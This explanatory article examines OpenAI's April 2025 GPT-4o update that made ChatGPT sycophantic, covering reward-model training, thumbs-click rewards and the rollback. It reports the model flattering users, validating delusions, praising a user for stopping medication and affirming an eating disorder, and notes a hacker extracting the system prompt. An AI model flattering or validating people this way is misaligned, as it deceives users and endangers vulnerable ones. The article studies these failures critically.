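# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and the use of user feedback as a training reward

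## How is a chatbot trained on rewards, and what is sycophancy?

OpenAI, an American company, makes the chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people used it each week in spring 2025, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the rollback. ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, a large language model, which is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and risky plans, and on 28 April it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI attributed the update's behaviour to several changes in training, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Judging that explanation requires knowing what a reward does in training and what researchers mean by sycophancy, OpenAI's word for the behaviour.

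### From text predictor to assistant

In pre-training, developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting "base model" can continue almost any document, but it is a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's second and longer post, describes the company's version of the process. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the company gathers ideal responses written by humans or existing models and trains the base model to imitate them. The next is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt. The training system scores each response and adjusts the model slightly to make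 high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Any score used this way is a reward signal.

Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers instead of giving it good, human-written answers to imitate, so the model can arrive at answers that nobody wrote. Some of these will score well for reasons the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking.

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between the model's launch in May 2024 and May 2025. Each update involved new post-training and typically combined small changes that staff had tested separately.

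### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Some tasks are easy to score because a computer can run the code or check the proof. The quality of a reply to a worried parent is a matter of human judgement, and no company can pay people to read every response a model writes in training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge each response.

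OpenAI published the classic method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the fine-tuning step and then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs in which one response is marked as better than the other, and ranking nine gives 36. OpenAI trained the reward model on these pairs, which covered about 33,000 prompts.

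Raters see two outputs and say only which is better, although giving each a mark out of ten would be simpler. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this is because people use marks inconsistently, and one person's seven is another's five.

The mathematics is short. The reward model gives a number r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x. Training assumes that the chance of a person preferring y to another response y′ depends only on the gap between their numbers:

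P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of zero between two responses' scores means that people are equally likely to pick either one. A gap of 1 means that they pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices, but the fit can't be perfect because raters disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that the method fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and their own researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

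Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant toward responses that the reward model scores highly, with a brake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal in its standard form (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback):

maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. Training penalises this movement because the reward model is only an approximation, and its mistakes matter more the harder training optimises for its scores. β sets the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes the model toward high-reward responses and away from its starting behaviour. When β is large, the penalty for moving away is small relative to the reward.

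### What a thumbs click leaves out

A user-feedback reward replaces hired raters with the reactions of ordinary users. OpenAI's first post lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the signals the company uses to teach its models, but gives no detail. Meta has published much more detail. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love Reaction", a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave by pressing and holding on a message. They assembled a million responses, each labelled 1 (heart) or 0 (no heart), and trained a reward model to estimate the probability of a heart from the response and up to ten turns of the preceding conversation.

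Such a label applies to a single response. When a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, the prompt's effect cancels out, because a cheerful topic lifts both answers equally. A click involves no second answer, so the topic, the user's mood and the earlier conversation all affect the score. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), another account of work at Meta, reports this problem. The ratio of positive to negative clicks differed a good deal between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, and a reward model could do well by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the answer. Users also tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question, and to press it at the end of a chat, when they were saying thank you and good night.

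Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages, and Han and colleagues raised that share to 10% in the training data so that the reward model had enough examples to learn from. The "no heart" label covers users who were bored, users who were happy and users who never found the button. A thumbs-down is more informative because, according to OpenAI, it usually means something went wrong.

Finally, users get no instructions for rating responses. The InstructGPT contractors had written guidelines and a shared chat room where they could ask the researchers questions. A ChatGPT user can click thumbs up or thumbs down for any reason or none. But Han and colleagues argue that contractors who follow a company's guidelines may not want what users want, while clicks come from the people the product is for. That is a fair argument for collecting clicks, but it doesn't settle how much weight they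 should have in training.

### Several rewards at once

Every large developer uses more than one score. OpenAI's list of what it tries to reward includes whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its *Model Spec* (its public document on how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The company writes that "the set of reward signals, and their relative weighting" shapes how the final model behaves, and that every signal has its quirks.

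Changing how much each score counts can change which reply wins. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reply correcting the user scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 90% of the total and approval for 10%, the correction wins by 0.75 to 0.54. If each counts for half, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.55. It wins whenever approval counts for more than a third. This can happen without anyone asking for flattery or making the accuracy score worse, because accuracy now counts for less of the total.

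Real systems are more complicated than a weighted sum of two numbers, but Han and colleagues found the same kind of tradeoff. They trained three versions of a model, with the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3 and the weight on the heart-predicting reward set to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts. Predicted hearts rose with the weight, while the helpfulness score fell, most at a weight of 0.3. OpenAI's posts don't disclose its weights or its rule for combining signals.

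### What counts as sycophancy

In everyday English, a sycophant flatters powerful people for personal gain. Most researchers who study chatbots ignore motive and look only at the output. In the sense that fits the April episode, sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the user's interests do not justify. It comes in several forms, and a model can show one without showing the others.

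The plainest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked chatbots factual questions and added a hesitant wrong guess from the user. The guess cut accuracy by up to 27%, with Meta's Llama 2 the worst affected. They also asked the chatbots to analyze famous poems attributed to the wrong poet. The chatbots often accepted the error, for example treating John Donne's "Song" as a work by Sylvia Plath, although they could name the right poet when asked directly.

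A chatbot can also give up a correct answer when challenged. When Sharma and colleagues replied to its first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Backing down is sometimes right, so *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one "regressive" and the reverse "progressive".

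A chatbot can also be sycophantic by giving unearned praise, even when no fact is in dispute. In the same 2023 experiments, chatbots commented more warmly on a poem, an argument or a maths solution when the user claimed to have written it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version dated two weeks before the April update, includes an example in which a user shares a haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room. A reply breaks the spec's rules if it praises the imagery without mentioning that the poem ignores the 5-7-5 syllable pattern.

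The last form is validating a user's feelings or plans. The *Model Spec* also includes an example of this, in which a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, and the model must not reassure him that she will. Tests of this form can't rely on an answer key, so the ELEPHANT benchmark scores open-ended advice on whether it validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance, and accepts the user's framing of the situation.

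Researchers have studied some kinds of sycophancy much more than others. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 papers by whether the sycophancy concerned the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it was open or came through tone, framing and omission. Many papers fit more than one of the four resulting categories.

| Papers on each form | Checkable claims | Opinions and values | The user's abilities or character | The user's feelings |
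|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

OpenAI's description of its April update, with its flattery, validated doubts and fuelled anger, sits largely in the two thin columns on the right.

Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Dropping a correct answer after pushback rated highest, and unwarranted praise averaged 1.74. Deference through tone or the avoidance of criticism averaged 0.21, close to neutral. A model's ranking can depend on which kind of sycophancy a test measures. SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual objections, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers, while ELEPHANT ranks Gemini as the least. So when a developer truthfully reports that sycophancy has fallen, the claim may cover only one kind.

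### When agreement is the right answer

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so a test that only counted agreement would give a good score to a useless chatbot that contradicted everyone. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by using a grader that first classifies the user's claim. Categories include valid, refuted, contested among experts, a matter of faith or values, and a private experience that no outsider can verify. The grader then examines the chatbot's response and flags it only if it fails to challenge a claim that called for a challenge.

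*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that sycophancy requires three conditions: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the response moves toward that cue, and accuracy or independent judgement suffers as a result. The third condition matters most, and a response can meet it without making a factual error. The *Model Spec* draws a similar line. On objective questions, the facts in the answer must not change with the user's phrasing, though the chatbot may sympathise with why someone holds a mistaken view. On subjective questions, such as a request to critique somebody's work, it should give reasons and constructive criticism.

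Applying any of these definitions requires information that a click does not contain. A thumbs-up under "you're right" looks the same whether or not the user was right, so a reward model trained only on clicks cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Research before 2025

Researchers had described this problem before April 2025. In September 2021 Ajeya Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, compared people who train powerful AI to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are "Sycophants", who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. Cotra argued that human raters are fallible and will sometimes approve of bad behaviour because it looks good, so training on their approval can produce a model that pursues approval itself. Her main worry was future systems far more capable than a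 chatbot. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic built a test in which users describe their own views before asking a question. They found a more mundane version of the problem, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) summarises as models tending to repeat back the answer a user prefers. Sharma and colleagues then studied real products on free-form tasks instead of such staged prompts. They found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Meta, and attributed it partly to human preference judgements.

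That diagnosis became the common view. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of the experts agreed that learning from human preferences is the main cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) complicates that view. It tested 13 openly available checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five model families, covering stages from the base model to release. Every base model already deferred to a claim in the prompt, before any human had rated its answers. But dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models and present in every checkpoint after post-training.

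## What did the April 2025 update do, and how was it withdrawn?

The update was live for less than a week. OpenAI staff called the April version of GPT-4o HH and the late-March version before it GG, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

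### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. That day Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI's release notes list better choices about when to save memories, stronger problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" meant to make the model more proactive in guiding conversations.

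According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), the update went only to ChatGPT at first. OpenAI gave no new benchmark scores, and developers could not use the update through the API, which connects outside software to OpenAI's models. Without API access, it was hard for outside researchers to run large batches of test prompts during the few days the update was available, and most of the public evidence about it consists of screenshots.

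Complaints began almost at once. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) reports that Altman acknowledged the problem that Friday. Over the weekend, users posted many examples on X and Reddit while OpenAI's staff monitored usage and feedback. OpenAI later wrote that by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as expected. That night Altman posted that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and promised some fixes that day and more during the week.

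OpenAI made its first fix late on Sunday 27 April by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, and the ChatGPT teams met at its San Francisco headquarters to work out what had gone wrong. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday afternoon Altman announced that free users were back on the older version and that paying users would follow (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*). All users had the older version by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*.

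OpenAI published its first explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. In the second, it said it had not proactively announced the change because it expected "a fairly subtle update", and admitted that this was poor communication. That explanation seems slightly inconsistent with Altman's post advertising a better personality.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, says the episode lasted about three and a half days. A user who got HH on the first day and lost it at the end of the rollback would have had it for about five days.

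### What users reported

Many of the examples were jokes. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Another, on Reddit, proposed selling literal "shit on a stick". VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. In a third, which CNN (2025) described as clearly made up, a user said they had sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster from a runaway trolley. ChatGPT answered that the choice wasn't "wrong" and showed what the user valued.

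A good-humoured person might play along with any of these, so they are weak evidence of a serious fault. ChatGPT's response to a test by the writer Josh Whiton is harder to excuse. Whiton asked about his IQ in deliberately misspelled, ungrammatical English, and ChatGPT estimated it at 130 to 145, which is higher than at least roughly 98% of people. VentureBeat (2025) reported the exchange on 28 April, while the rollback was under way.

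Other reports came from ordinary, sincere use. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) described asking for feedback on ideas for an outline and being told that the material was "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". Goldman enjoyed the praise at first, but then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever point out a second-rate idea. A Reddit user wrote about a friend who was asking ChatGPT for help with a relationship. The user said ChatGPT had once been good at this, but now told the friend that every negative thought was correct and that the couple should break up. The story is second-hand, but it involves a real decision and fits OpenAI's description of a model that validated doubts and urged impulsive actions.

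The most alarming examples concern mental health, and later accounts have blurred some of them. In the first of two separate exchanges about stopping medication, a user said they had stopped their "meds" and begun a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you." Gerken's BBC article, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, traced this exchange to a Reddit post, and OpenAI declined to comment on it. Neither the BBC nor CNN established whether the user was serious.

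The second exchange was a test. The user claimed to have stopped medication and left their family, and said the family was making radio signals come through the walls. ChatGPT praised the user's strength and courage and did not challenge the delusion. An AI commentary account on X, @AISafetyMemes, had posted the message as an example prompt, and a later VentureBeat article described the user as pretending. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) nevertheless lists the message as a user's claim and does not indicate that it was staged.

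The eating-disorder case was also staged. A user pretended to have a disorder, described embracing hunger and dizziness, and asked for affirmations celebrating that state, which ChatGPT provided. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in an AI newsletter, credits the report to Bloomberg.

Other cases are harder to classify. Nolan described a screenshot in which someone said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and ChatGPT answered, "That's incredibly powerful." The BBC reported another screenshot that appeared to show ChatGPT praising a user who was angry at someone for asking for directions. One X user posted a conversation that, by the user's own description, ended in an open endorsement of terrorism.

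Staged prompts are still useful evidence. The model receives only text, so a sincere user who typed the same words in the same setting could have received much the same answer. But a staged prompt cannot show that anybody was harmed. Screenshots can also leave out earlier messages, saved memories and custom instructions, any of which may have shaped the reply. In these reports, nobody gave GG the same prompts, which would have been the simplest way to measure what the update had changed.

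### The system-prompt patch

The system prompt was the quickest thing to fix because OpenAI could rewrite it without retraining the model. The company did not publish the old and new wording in its two posts. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked GPT-4o into revealing both versions, and Goldman reported how they compared.

The old prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences during the conversation and to "try to match the user's vibe". The new one instructed it to engage warmly but honestly, be direct, and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The old instruction could have made the sycophancy worse, because matching the tone of a furious or elated user is close to agreeing with them.

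Goldman describes the new prompt as the one in use after the rollback, but OpenAI says it changed the prompt the night before the rollback began. The most likely explanation is that Sunday's wording stayed in place, which would make both accounts true. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, wrote on Monday that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since "found an antidote".

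The prompt was only part of the problem, though McLaughlin's post could suggest it was all of it. Lambert points out that the update brought new weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as well as a new prompt. McLaughlin said only that GPT-4o should be "slightly better" after the patch. OpenAI says the patch quickly reduced much of the harm, but it still withdrew the model, which it would be unlikely to have done if changing the prompt had been enough.

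Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, gave a more general reason in a question-and-answer session on Reddit hours after the rollback. Jang said that system prompts can influence tone but are too blunt to produce something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully, so OpenAI was relying more on training. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Goldman he worried that telling a model not to be sycophantic might teach it to avoid sycophancy only where people would notice.

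### What the rollback restored

In its first post, OpenAI wrote that users were back on "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG. OpenAI says it restored "the previous GPT‑4o version", and its release notes list the last GPT-4o update before April's on 27 March 2025. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a version from November 2024, which is therefore probably a mistake.

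OpenAI had presented GG, the March update, as "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative", with better coding and a clearer style. But on 22 April, two days before HH began to reach users, Crouse (2025) reported in *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* that people already found GG too eager to please. In Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes, users complained that the chatbot was relentlessly chipper and did not push back on even their worst ideas. OpenAI had known about the tendency since at least February, when members of its model behaviour team told The Verge, a technology news site, that they wanted to remove "empty praise".

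*Personality and Persuasion*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing written just after the rollback, also describes GPT-4o as having grown more sycophantic for some time. Even before the update, it differed starkly from o3, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model. On this account, HH made GPT-4o's existing sycophancy worse, which brought it to wider attention.

Altman's Sunday-night post supports that view. He blamed the last couple of updates for making the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI still spent Monday and Tuesday restoring GG because, they report, going back further would have meant losing the March update's gains in maths, science and coding.

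It is difficult to tell from the published examples how much milder GG was. After the rollback, Anna Stewart of CNN asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It said she might be one in a metaphorical sense, but that there was no evidence that any human is a literal deity. That reply is far more sensible than the one in Nolan's screenshot, but the earlier user had announced a belief rather than asked a question, and a chatbot may handle that kind of prompt worse.

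Two weeks after the update, Wilkins wrote in *AI Brown-Nosing Is Becoming a Huge Problem for Society* that there was little evidence of a real fix. The main example was an exchange in which the musician Giorgio Momurder simulated a paranoid break and ChatGPT insisted that the persecution was real. Wilkins does not date the test, so it could have run on either version. The complaints from before 24 April are better evidence that the earlier version was sycophantic, and the sudden outcry afterwards is the best evidence that the updated version was worse. The rollback reduced the sycophancy but did not eliminate it. Not everyone welcomed the rollback. Jang said some users had liked the outgoing, emoji-heavy personality and found it useful for brainstorming.

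### Which harms can be attributed to the update

HH can only have contributed to harm from conversations between 24 and 29 April 2025. Many of the most serious reports about ChatGPT fall outside those dates or are not dated precisely enough to tell.

The best-known case came before the update. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April, thirteen days before the rollout began. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025) reported. In a later statement on the litigation, OpenAI (2025) said the complaint had used selected portions of the chats that required more context. The claims concern GG and earlier versions of GPT-4o, since HH had not yet been released to the public.

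Other warning signs had come earlier, in March, when Altman and other company leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. GG reached users only on 27 March, so some of those conversations may well have begun on an even older version.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Their article describes an accountant whom ChatGPT told that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter who came to believe he had invented a formula that would break the internet. It dates such cases to the spring and summer of 2025 and does not tie them to HH, the version released in April. Georgetown Law's brief describes similar cases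 a few paragraphs after the April screenshots, so a hurried reader could mistake them all for results of that one release.

The length of these episodes also counts against that reading. Some people were absorbed in such conversations for weeks or months, and GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August. Even someone who used it throughout late April would have talked to HH for only a few days. The update might still have deepened a delusion that was already forming, or started one that continued under GG, but showing this would require dated transcripts.

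No death or hospitalisation has been clearly linked to those five days, but that is only weak reassurance. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI was not yet searching their conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

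## What does OpenAI say went wrong in training, and how well is it supported?

OpenAI explained GPT-4o's sycophancy twice. In a post on 29 April, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", but said little more about the cause. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called that post "relatively thin". OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May, and most later discussion of the cause relies on it.

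### The account of 2 May

In its second post, OpenAI wrote that the update combined several "candidate improvements", including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which "had looked beneficial individually". One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI said the clicks then pushed the model further toward agreeable answers, and memory sometimes made things worse.

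That summary overstates OpenAI's confidence. The company stated as fact what the update contained, but hedged nearly everything it said about the effects.

| Claim | How OpenAI worded it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs clicks | Stated as fact |
| Each change looked good when tested alone | Stated as fact |
| The combination caused the sycophancy | "early assessment"; the changes "may have played a part" |
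| The changes weakened the primary reward signal | "we believe" |
| User feedback made the shift larger | It "can sometimes" favour agreeable answers, "likely amplifying" the shift |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | "in some cases", with no evidence of a broad increase |

The caution was reasonable because OpenAI had begun the rollback only four days earlier, but it does not appear to have published a final assessment since.

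OpenAI's claim that each change looked beneficial on its own is weaker evidence than it seems that only their combination caused the trouble. The company admits in the same post that none of its pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, so one change could have made the model far more sycophantic and still have looked beneficial on every test that staff ran.

OpenAI's claim that the changes "weakened the influence" of its primary reward signal is hard to assess because it has never described that signal. The signal could be a reward model trained on contractors' comparisons, a score for following the *Model Spec*, or something else. The quoted phrase is also ambiguous. OpenAI may have deliberately lowered the signal's weight, or it may only have added another score, which reduces the share of every existing one. Nor does OpenAI explain how fresher data, which is not a reward, could have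 weakened the signal. One guess is that the new data changed the model that reinforcement learning started from, leaving the primary signal with more to correct.

If the primary signal was holding sycophancy in check, something must already have been encouraging it before April. OpenAI does not identify what it was. One candidate is human preferences, which Sharma and colleagues partly blamed for sycophancy.

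### Was the thumbs reward new?

OpenAI's two posts seem inconsistent about whether using thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in training was new. In the first, OpenAI described this feedback as an established part of how it teaches its models. Three days later, it wrote that the April update had "introduced" a reward based on that feedback.

Several readers concluded from the second post that OpenAI had never used clicks as a reward before. This surprised Willison, because the company had been collecting clicks for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the InstructGPT paper, also thought this was the first time.

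Lambert suggests a way to reconcile the posts, writing that OpenAI trains on user feedback "likely indirectly". OpenAI can use clicks to improve a model without making them a reward in reinforcement learning. Staff might train the model to imitate well-liked conversations, or study disliked ones to find faults. They can also compare click rates when deciding which version to release, as OpenAI says it does in its A/B tests, which give a new model to a small group of users. On this reading, the April update was the first to use clicks as a direct reward.

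The word "additional" could also mean that OpenAI already had a thumbs-based reward and added a second. Lambert's reading is more likely, because OpenAI gave the signal as an example of what changed in this update. The first post, written before the rollback was complete, may also just have been loosely worded.

Either way, the first post's criticism of short-term feedback is compatible with the second post, because a feedback click records how someone felt about an answer at that moment, not whether the advice turned out well a month later.

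How much the thumbs reward can explain depends on whether it was new in April. If OpenAI had used it for years without much trouble, the likely mistake in April was giving it too much weight. If it was new, it cannot explain why users were already complaining about GG, the March version.

### The New York Times account

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation than OpenAI does. They report that teams at the company examined what went into HH and "discovered the culprit": training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Their article does not also blame memory or fresher data, and it includes none of OpenAI's hedges.

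Their account draws on interviews with current and former employees, so it does more than repeat the posts. But it does not explain how the teams reached their conclusion. Picking the most suspicious item from a list of changes gives much weaker evidence than retraining the model without that item and checking whether the flattery goes away. The teams gathered on Monday 28 April, and OpenAI was publicly blaming short-term feedback by Tuesday night, which left little time for retraining before that first explanation.

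According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the April model with slightly different recipes, then narrowed them to a handful for A/B testing. Staff could have given all these versions the same sycophancy test and looked for the ingredient that the most sycophantic ones shared. If they did, OpenAI has not published the results.

The way OpenAI chose among those versions may also have contributed. HH stood out because users in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. Picking the model users like best can favour an agreeable one, even if it wasn't trained on their clicks. The new reward and the final choice could therefore both have favoured a more agreeable model.

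### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has disclosed almost none of the figures outsiders would need to check its explanation. It has not said how much the thumbs reward counted relative to the other rewards, or how strongly training pushed the model toward high scores.

OpenAI also has not explained how it turned clicks into a reward. Lambert infers that it trained a reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs up or thumbs down, much as Meta did with heart reactions.

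Even if Lambert is right, it is unclear whether OpenAI treated the two buttons as equal and opposite or gave one more weight, how it handled the many answers that nobody rated, and whether it corrected for topics that attract more clicks. OpenAI defends the signal by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is a decent reason to learn from complaints, though some users surely click thumbs-down because the chatbot corrected them. It is a weaker reason to reward thumbs-up clicks, which Lambert suspects are related to answers that bait people into engaging.

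The size of the change is unknown too. OpenAI has released no sycophancy scores for HH and GG, and outsiders had little chance to produce their own. In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed as open questions how the update performed on internal safety metrics and how it compared with earlier models. Adler asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

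The most useful missing evidence is an ablation, an experiment in which developers remove one change at a time and retrain the model. Two retrained models would go a long way:

- **HH without the thumbs reward.** If this model were as sycophantic as HH, the clicks would not have been necessary for the problem.
- **GG with the thumbs reward and no other changes.** If this model were as sycophantic as HH, the clicks would have been sufficient to cause it.

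If neither model were very sycophantic, OpenAI's explanation that a combination of changes caused the sycophancy would be much better supported. Training the two models would take time and money, but far less than training GPT-4o from scratch, because only the post-training would need repeating.

### Clicks, memory or a combination

Many outside commentators mainly blamed the thumbs reward. Lowe wrote that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, went further, arguing that rewards should never come from users. In his view, a model that games user ratings learns to manipulate people, which is a worse result than the bad maths produced by a model that games a maths test.

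Lambert gives the most detailed technical version of this argument. In the ChinaTalk interview *The AI Attention War*, Lambert said that the thumbs reward had overpowered the other signals because a model as capable as GPT-4o could raise it easily. That is a plausible reading of OpenAI's post, but it goes beyond what the company wrote. In the earlier newsletter, Lambert had stated a general rule that reinforcement learning always optimizes the simplest reward. This is too strong, because a reward that is easy to raise has little effect on the total if its weight is tiny.

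Users' clicks may also differ from contractors' ratings. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suggested that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. With a thumbs click, the user always does both. Someone who has just described their business plan has a much greater stake in hearing that it is good than a contractor reading about a stranger's plan.

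The complaints about GG are the main problem with blaming the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward alone, at least if OpenAI first used that reward in HH. The original system prompt, which told the model to match the user's "vibe", is another problem with that explanation, but OpenAI did not list it among the things that went wrong.

Willison, who already distrusted ChatGPT's use of past conversations, read OpenAI's second post as saying that memory might have contributed to the sycophancy. Lambert notes that memory includes stored facts, custom instructions and searches through old chats. It is hard to test because staff would have to invent users with realistic histories, and no set of invented users could cover everybody.

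ChatGPT had offered memory since 2024, so the feature alone cannot explain a sudden change on 24 April. The new training might have made the model worse at using what it remembered about people, but OpenAI's evidence covers only some cases, which makes memory a weak candidate for the main cause.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that the root of the issue was the extreme difficulty of aligning a model "to the precise values you want". That difficulty explains why such a failure could happen, but it was just as great in March, so it doesn't explain what changed in April.

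The most likely explanation is that the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused most of the increase in sycophancy, in a model that already tended to flatter users and had a system prompt that encouraged it to mirror them. This would explain the complaints about GG, the sharp change on release and the partial success of the prompt fix, and it fits the Times report. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a single good ablation could overturn this explanation.

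### Was the flattery deliberate?

OpenAI wanted people to like the new personality. It wrote in its first post that the update's adjustments "aimed at improving the model's default personality". Joanne Jang, its head of model behaviour, said in a Reddit Q&A that the company wanted a default that "might be palatable for all users", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with*. Jang added that this was "not feasible", but that OpenAI had to make some progress.

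VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that Jang called the sycophancy unintentional and acknowledged that giving too much weight to short-term feedback was a mistake. Will Depue, another OpenAI employee, gave much the same explanation on X. Both accounts match the company's first post, but they don't independently confirm it because they came from OpenAI employees.

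Jang's remark "We didn't bake in enough nuance" is also poor evidence about what went wrong in the April update, because sources disagree about what it refers to. VentureBeat connects it to earlier efforts to reduce hallucinations (confident false statements), which had made models hedge too much. Georgetown Law presents it as a comment on how OpenAI incorporated user feedback.

Some commentators think OpenAI wanted the flattery. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, argued that the episode revealed the company's goals, because people claim to want honesty but really want adulation disguised as it. The Decoder reports a more specific claim by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to flatter users because they were extremely sensitive to honest analysis of their personalities. Parakhin said the flattery remained even with memory turned off because a separate,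 more honest model would cost too much.

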